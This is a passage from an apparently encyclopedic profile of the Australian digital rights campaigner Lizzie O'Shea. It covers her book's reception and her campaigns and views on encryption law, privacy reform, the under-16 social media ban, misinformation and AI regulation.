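
Barker, who reviewed *Future Histories* on his own website, calls it a "manifesto" for a more socialist society and says he probably agrees with less than half of it. He still found it entertaining and thought O'Shea connected past events to current ones well. He disagrees with her politics but does not challenge her history.

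Herbert's review for the Perth news site OUTinPerth, *'Future Histories' explores how the past informs our digital future*, is more sympathetic. But she observes that restructuring society away from the market is "not a new concept", that Karl Marx had similar hopes and that the world is moving further from them. O'Shea could hardly object to the first point, since her argument is that old ideas are useful. The last is more serious, because a reader who accepts the history may still wonder why these ideas would succeed now when they have failed before.

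Penguin Random House, which distributes Verso's books in the United States, quotes other reviews on its page for *Future Histories* to promote the book. Even in these extracts, the library magazine Choice calls the book's perspective "polemical and eclectic", and Hettie O'Brien in the Times Literary Supplement calls its approach "avowedly episodic"; both descriptions fit the Thames chapter.

O'Shea does not seem to have answered her reviewers, but York asked her in 2026 what had changed since she wrote the book. O'Shea replied that she had recently wondered whether some of it held up, and had decided that the fundamentals did, because people still present old debates about how to distribute power as new debates about technology.

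She thought technology companies had become more powerful and harder to understand, particularly in artificial intelligence, an industry she says they built on years of exploiting personal information. She also thought people had come to distrust governments much more since the pandemic. This distrust is a problem for the book, since she wants public agencies to test software and set standards, and voters who distrust those agencies are unlikely to give them more power. O'Shea recognised that campaigners like her were in an uncomfortable position, because they rely on public scepticism to "fuel the fire" of their campaigns but need people to stay invested in democracy.

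### Journalism and broadcasting

O'Shea has written for the New York Times, the Guardian, the Sydney Morning Herald, The New Republic and the American socialist magazine Jacobin. She comments regularly on Australian television and radio, and her broadcasting includes the podcast *Burning Platforms*.

Her essay *Reclaiming the future from the digital colonialists* (O'Shea, 2017), in the winter 2017 issue of Overland, was an early version of part of the book. In it, O'Shea argues that invention is usually collective, disputing the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that the pursuit of profit drove innovation and that entrepreneurs were vital to it. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at a publicly funded research organisation, with colleagues to talk to, and chose not to profit from it. Volunteers and companies have built open-source software by sharing code that anyone can alter. She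 argues that copyright and patents now hold back this sort of cooperation.

O'Shea cites Juicero as an example of what the profit motive produces instead. The start-up raised over US$120 million and launched a US$700 internet-connected juice press. Bloomberg journalists then discovered that customers could squeeze the juice packs by hand.

Juicero is a very funny example but not a very fair one, because it closed in September 2017, soon after the essay came out, and Schumpeter would have expected a bad product to fail. Berners-Lee is better evidence that an enormously important invention can come from outside the market, though his example does not show that most could. The essay is most convincing where O'Shea makes the smaller claim that the usual stories about lone geniuses leave out the colleagues, investors and users who helped them.

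She ends the essay with the Tech Workers Coalition, which organises employees in the industry, and suggests that these workers could use their skills and bargaining power to change what companies build. During the COVID-19 pandemic, she argued in the American magazine The Baffler that there is no such thing as unskilled labour. In *History Shows Radical Futures Are Possible w/ Lizzie O'Shea*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us from the same period, she and the host, Paris Marx, discussed whether public praise for essential workers could change how people think about work and the economy.

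## Campaigns and views on surveillance, online safety and AI

O'Shea and her allies campaigned unsuccessfully against the Assistance and Access Act, a 2018 Australian law that lets agencies require technology companies to help them access protected communications. In June 2019, six months after the campaign failed, the international digital rights organisation Access Now gave her a Human Rights Hero award for it.

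### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's phones hold the keys, so neither the company that runs the app nor police who intercept the messages with a warrant can read them.

The government said terrorists and child abusers were using encryption to hide, and that encryption affected about nine in ten of ASIO's priority cases. Under the Act, agencies can ask a company for voluntary help or issue one of two compulsory notices. A technical assistance notice requires the company to give help it can already provide. A technical capability notice, which the Attorney-General issues with the communications minister's approval, can require the company to build something new.

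Under the Act, a notice cannot require a company to build a "systemic weakness" or a new way of decrypting messages, and agencies still need a warrant for anything that required one before. But the definition of "systemic" excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Police seeking a suspect's messages could not make the company weaken its app for everyone, but they might try to require an altered update, for the suspect's phone alone, that copies each message before the app encrypts it.

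In *A guide for defending encryption*, an edited version of her award speech, O'Shea argued that a tool created for a legitimate purpose "can be used for any purpose". She thought weakening encryption to catch criminals would expose everyone to them, because hospitals, banks, public transport and the energy grid all rely on it to keep intruders out. The dispute is therefore about whether a company can weaken the security of one phone without making others less safe.

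She has a good point, because an update that works on one phone will probably work on others of the same model, and somebody could steal it. In 2017 attackers used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals in England. That tool exploited a flaw already in Microsoft Windows, so the attack supports O'Shea's complaint about agencies stockpiling "digital weapons" more than her complaint about the Act.

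Other parts of her case were weaker. She said law enforcement already had plenty of powers, but a power to intercept messages is little use to police who cannot read them. She also said the Act let agencies force companies to break encryption "without a warrant or any meaningful accountability process". She left out the limits on decryption and the continuing need for warrants, though she was right that no judge has to approve a notice. In 2020 James Renwick, then the official monitor of national security laws, recommended that an independent body approve compulsory notices.

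O'Shea used much of the speech to advise other campaigners. She told them to explain encryption in terms of patients and commuters as well as journalists and whistleblowers, and to look for allies outside the technology industry. The Australian campaign had approached unions, welfare organisations and health charities, and Digital Rights Watch had collected 15,000 submissions from the public. She claimed that the campaign had broken the two main parties' consensus on national security "for a brief moment". The Labor opposition criticised the bill, then voted for it on Parliament's last sitting day of the year.

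Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, presented the award. O'Shea said the campaign was "not a solo effort" and accepted on behalf of her colleagues at Digital Rights Watch and six other groups, including the campaign group GetUp!, Electronic Frontiers Australia and the Human Rights Law Centre. The newspaper Green Left calls it a 2018 award in its version of her speech, but she gave the speech on 11 June 2019.

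### The monitor's report

O'Shea returned to the Act in her October 2026 speech, which also covered the metadata retention scheme. She said Parliament had passed more than 100 national security bills in two decades, with an average of five days to consider each. She added that in July the monitor had raised concerns about overreach in "this body of law" and its chilling effect on political communication and the press.

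The July report covers espionage, foreign interference, sabotage and the theft of trade secrets, according to *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026), a summary from the office of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor. The monitor, Jake Blight, found most of these offences necessary because of a growing threat from foreign actors, but thought that parts of the law were too broad, complicated or redundant. A listener could easily conclude that he had criticised the encryption law, which was not the subject of the report.

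Some of his 20 recommendations would extend the criminal law. For instance, he wanted a new offence of coerced repatriation to cover foreign governments that pressure people into leaving Australia, often by threatening their relatives. Other recommendations would narrow the criminal law. The INSLM's media release, *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression*, proposes repealing some offences that punish people for "preparing to prepare" a crime.

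O'Shea's description is accurate for the press. In LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press*, Blight explained that one espionage offence, which carries up to 20 years in prison, has only three elements. A person must deal with information, the information must reach a foreign principal, and the person must be reckless about harming national security. Anything on the internet can reach a foreign government, so a journalist could meet the second element by posting a story about war crimes. Blight said that small outlets without large legal budgets were avoiding national security stories altogether. He wanted the offences themselves to include a protection for genuine journalism.

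### Why she puts privacy first

O'Shea told York that privacy was her "favorite right". She calls personal information the "raw material" of the platforms' business model. Platforms use it to work out what will keep each person watching and which advertisements to show them, and content that makes people angry or frightened often keeps them watching. She argues that if the law restricted the collection and use of personal information, platforms would gain less from spreading such content, and nobody in government would have to decide which posts were true.

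She made a similar argument on Melbourne radio in September 2024, saying that the business model depended on "engagement above all else" and that this made viral misinformation profitable (Toholka and Salmon, 2024, *Digital Rights Watch chair Lizzie O'Shea on Privacy and Misinformation*).

O'Shea's argument probably overestimates what privacy law can do. A platform that had no data about its users could still promote whatever was most popular and sell advertisements beside it. The European Union has had much stronger privacy law than Australia since 2018, and Europeans still see plenty of misinformation. But O'Shea claims only that privacy reform would reduce misinformation, and even if it did not, it would better protect people against data breaches.

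She wants four main changes to the Privacy Act 1988:

- **A right to deletion.** She said in 2026 that Australian adults had no such right and fewer privacy rights than Californians.
- **A right to sue over privacy harms.** Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only intentional or reckless ones. A broader right could also cover a company that was merely careless with its customers' records.
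- **Better processes for consent.** At present a company can often rely on a customer clicking "agree" on terms that hardly anyone reads.
- **A wider definition of personal information.** The Act covers information about a person whom somebody could reasonably identify, which leaves room for argument about data linked to a device instead of a name.

The second would suit a class action lawyer, and O'Shea's firm might well bring some of the cases. But it is hard to see who else would enforce the right because, as with the taxi drivers, few people would sue a large company on their own over a small loss.

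The government moved towards O'Shea's position on 31 August 2026, when it released a draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill that includes a right to erasure and stricter standards for consent, as So (2026) reported in *Federal government presents proposed updates to privacy laws accounting for AI*. This right is aimed at social media and search engines, according to Information Age's *Australians to gain 'right to erasure' under privacy reforms* (2026), so it may be narrower than the one O'Shea wants.

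The draft also contains a "fair and reasonable test". *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) says this would stop companies from collecting more information than they need or using it in ways people would never expect. The test could matter more than better consent forms because it would apply even when the customer had clicked "agree".

The government took submissions until 18 September, and *Privacy Reform* (2026), from the Attorney-General's Department, describes the bill as subject to further consideration. The draft gave nobody any new rights. In her October speech, O'Shea said privacy reform had "mostly withered on the vine" for five years, though she welcomed the recent movement.

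### The under-16 social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. O'Shea calls this a ban, although the government calls it a delay.

The government argued that social media was harming children's mental health and that platforms should be responsible for keeping children off it. It also wanted to support parents. Refusing a child an account may cut her off from all her friends, but saying no is easier when the rule applies to the whole class.

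O'Shea accepts that people have good reason to want action against technology companies. But she told York that the research on harm was still unclear, and that politicians had not listened to the young people affected. She blamed the Murdoch press and other large news organisations for pushing the idea, and the parties for competing to be toughest. She recalled that the bill went through in about six days, though it took eight.

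She objects mainly to the policy's effects. Age checks mean collecting more information about users of every age, and thieves may steal it. The law requires companies to destroy information they collect for this purpose, though, and bars them from accepting only government identification as proof of age. These rules reduce the risk if companies follow them.

She is also concerned about children who rely on social media for support, such as gay and transgender teenagers, children in remote areas and children who are unsafe at home. She mentioned an increase in calls to Kids Helpline, a counselling service. The increase fits her argument, but calls could have risen for other reasons, and children who call a counsellor have found some help.

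She argues that children who stay online despite the ban might be afraid to ask for help because they know they are not supposed to be there. The law punishes platforms, not children or parents, but a thirteen-year-old may not know that. Finally, a platform that can say it has no young users has less reason to design for their safety.

O'Shea said that, according to early data, about seven in ten young people who had held accounts were still using social media. She did not name the source and thought the situation could look different after a year. In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, which appears much more favourable to the government.

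Both figures could be right, because the regulator counted accounts and O'Shea counted children. A child with accounts on five platforms might lose three and keep two, or open a new one with a false date of birth. Counting children is the better way to measure whether the ban keeps them off social media. If O'Shea's figure is right, the ban is less effective, but fewer children have lost the online support she wants to protect.

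O'Shea prefers a Children's Online Privacy Code, which was in draft when York interviewed her. It would apply to any online service that children might use and would adjust consent rules to their age. For example, a service might have to tell a child when a parent had refused permission. She would go further and prohibit the commercial exploitation of children's information, including targeted advertising, and she thinks adults should have many of the same protections. The code would make social media less intrusive for children, but it would do little for the parent whose daughter is the only one in her class without an account, which is the best argument for the ban.

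### Duty of care and misinformation

O'Shea is more sympathetic to the government's proposed digital duty of care, which would legally require platforms to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. She likes the idea of a "flexible, overarching concept" and wants platforms to disclose what they know about harm, or the risk of it, and then act on it. This resembles her argument about car safety, since it makes the company that designed the product responsible for checking it.

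O'Shea thinks recent litigation against platforms in California and New Mexico might encourage Australia to add a right to sue companies that breach the duty. Her support for the duty depends on its details, because she recognises that it could fail to respect people's rights. A platform that is penalised for harmful posts but not for deleting harmless ones has an incentive to delete too much.

In 2024 the eSafety Commissioner tried and failed to make Elon Musk's company X remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church for users everywhere. O'Shea is not an admirer of Musk, but she thinks the regulator probably deserved to lose. Her reason is that if an Australian official could remove material worldwide, officials in other countries could claim the same power.

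Later that year, the government withdrew a misinformation bill that would have let the media regulator enforce standards for how platforms dealt with false material, though not order them to remove individual posts. O'Shea told York that such proposals relied on very broad grounds, such as public health and political stability, which governments could use to justify censorship. She would rather make platforms explain how they rank posts, report the most popular ones and publish libraries of their advertisements. These measures would help outsiders see what was spreading, but would not stop it.

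O'Shea has a similar objection to the 2024 law against doxxing, or publishing someone's personal details online to harm them. She said you could "drive a truck through" the ways of interpreting it, and feared that governments would use it against activists, particularly those campaigning over Gaza. The offence applies only if a reasonable person would consider the publication menacing or harassing, a stricter limit than her description suggests. Still, people disagree about when a protest becomes harassment, and a prosecution can do an activist a lot of harm even if it fails.

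### Artificial intelligence

O'Shea has criticised how organisations use AI. In Experimenta's *Human Rights and New Technology*, an interview for a series of art talks in Melbourne in 2023, she said that they impose automated systems on people and rarely offer any recourse when things go wrong. She saw strong incentives to hand both decisions and responsibility to machines, "with sometimes disastrous results".

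She did not give an example, but Australia's robodebt scheme is a notorious one. The government used averaged income figures to calculate welfare debts, then demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The calculation was simple enough to do by hand, which supports O'Shea's view that the danger depends as much on how institutions use a system and whether anyone can appeal as on how sophisticated the system is.

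O'Shea wants developers to respect privacy and look for discriminatory or harmful outcomes before they occur, and she calls the resulting delays "positive friction". She described AI's ability to show people things they might otherwise miss as "powerful and exciting", but complained that too much of its potential went into making a profit. The title of her 2025 article, *On its current trajectory, AI is inconsistent with democracy, sustainability, and autonomy*, is harsher, but applies only to AI's current trajectory.

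The government was more optimistic in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It wanted to attract investment, raise productivity and spread the benefits of AI. It dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk systems and chose to rely mainly on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise on risks. This avoids writing detailed rules for a technology that may soon change, but it works only if the existing laws are good enough. The government gave AI as one reason for updating the Privacy Act, so it seems to agree with O'Shea that this law, at least, is inadequate.

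Copyright law was also in dispute. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had raised the possibility of an exception letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted work without permission. O'Shea discussed it on Hammond-Errey's podcast, in an episode titled *Copyright, class action and cybersecurity... Shaping our digital future with Lizzie O'Shea*. The episode summary describes a need to weigh AI's "immense future potential" against present harms. The government ruled out the exception in October 2025. The issue is awkward for O'Shea, who argued in 2017 that copyright holds back cooperation. She could reasonably reply that volunteers choose to share their code, while artists may have had no choice about their work being used to train a commercial model.

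By October 2026 O'Shea was focusing on corporate power. She said in her speech that technology had concentrated it to a degree "not seen since the gilded age", the late nineteenth century, when a few industrialists dominated the American economy. She also argued that governments increasingly rely on the same companies for surveillance, which gives them less reason to restrain the industry. Her privacy reforms would address only part of this, because a company could obey every limit on its use of personal information and still own the computers and models that everyone else depends on.
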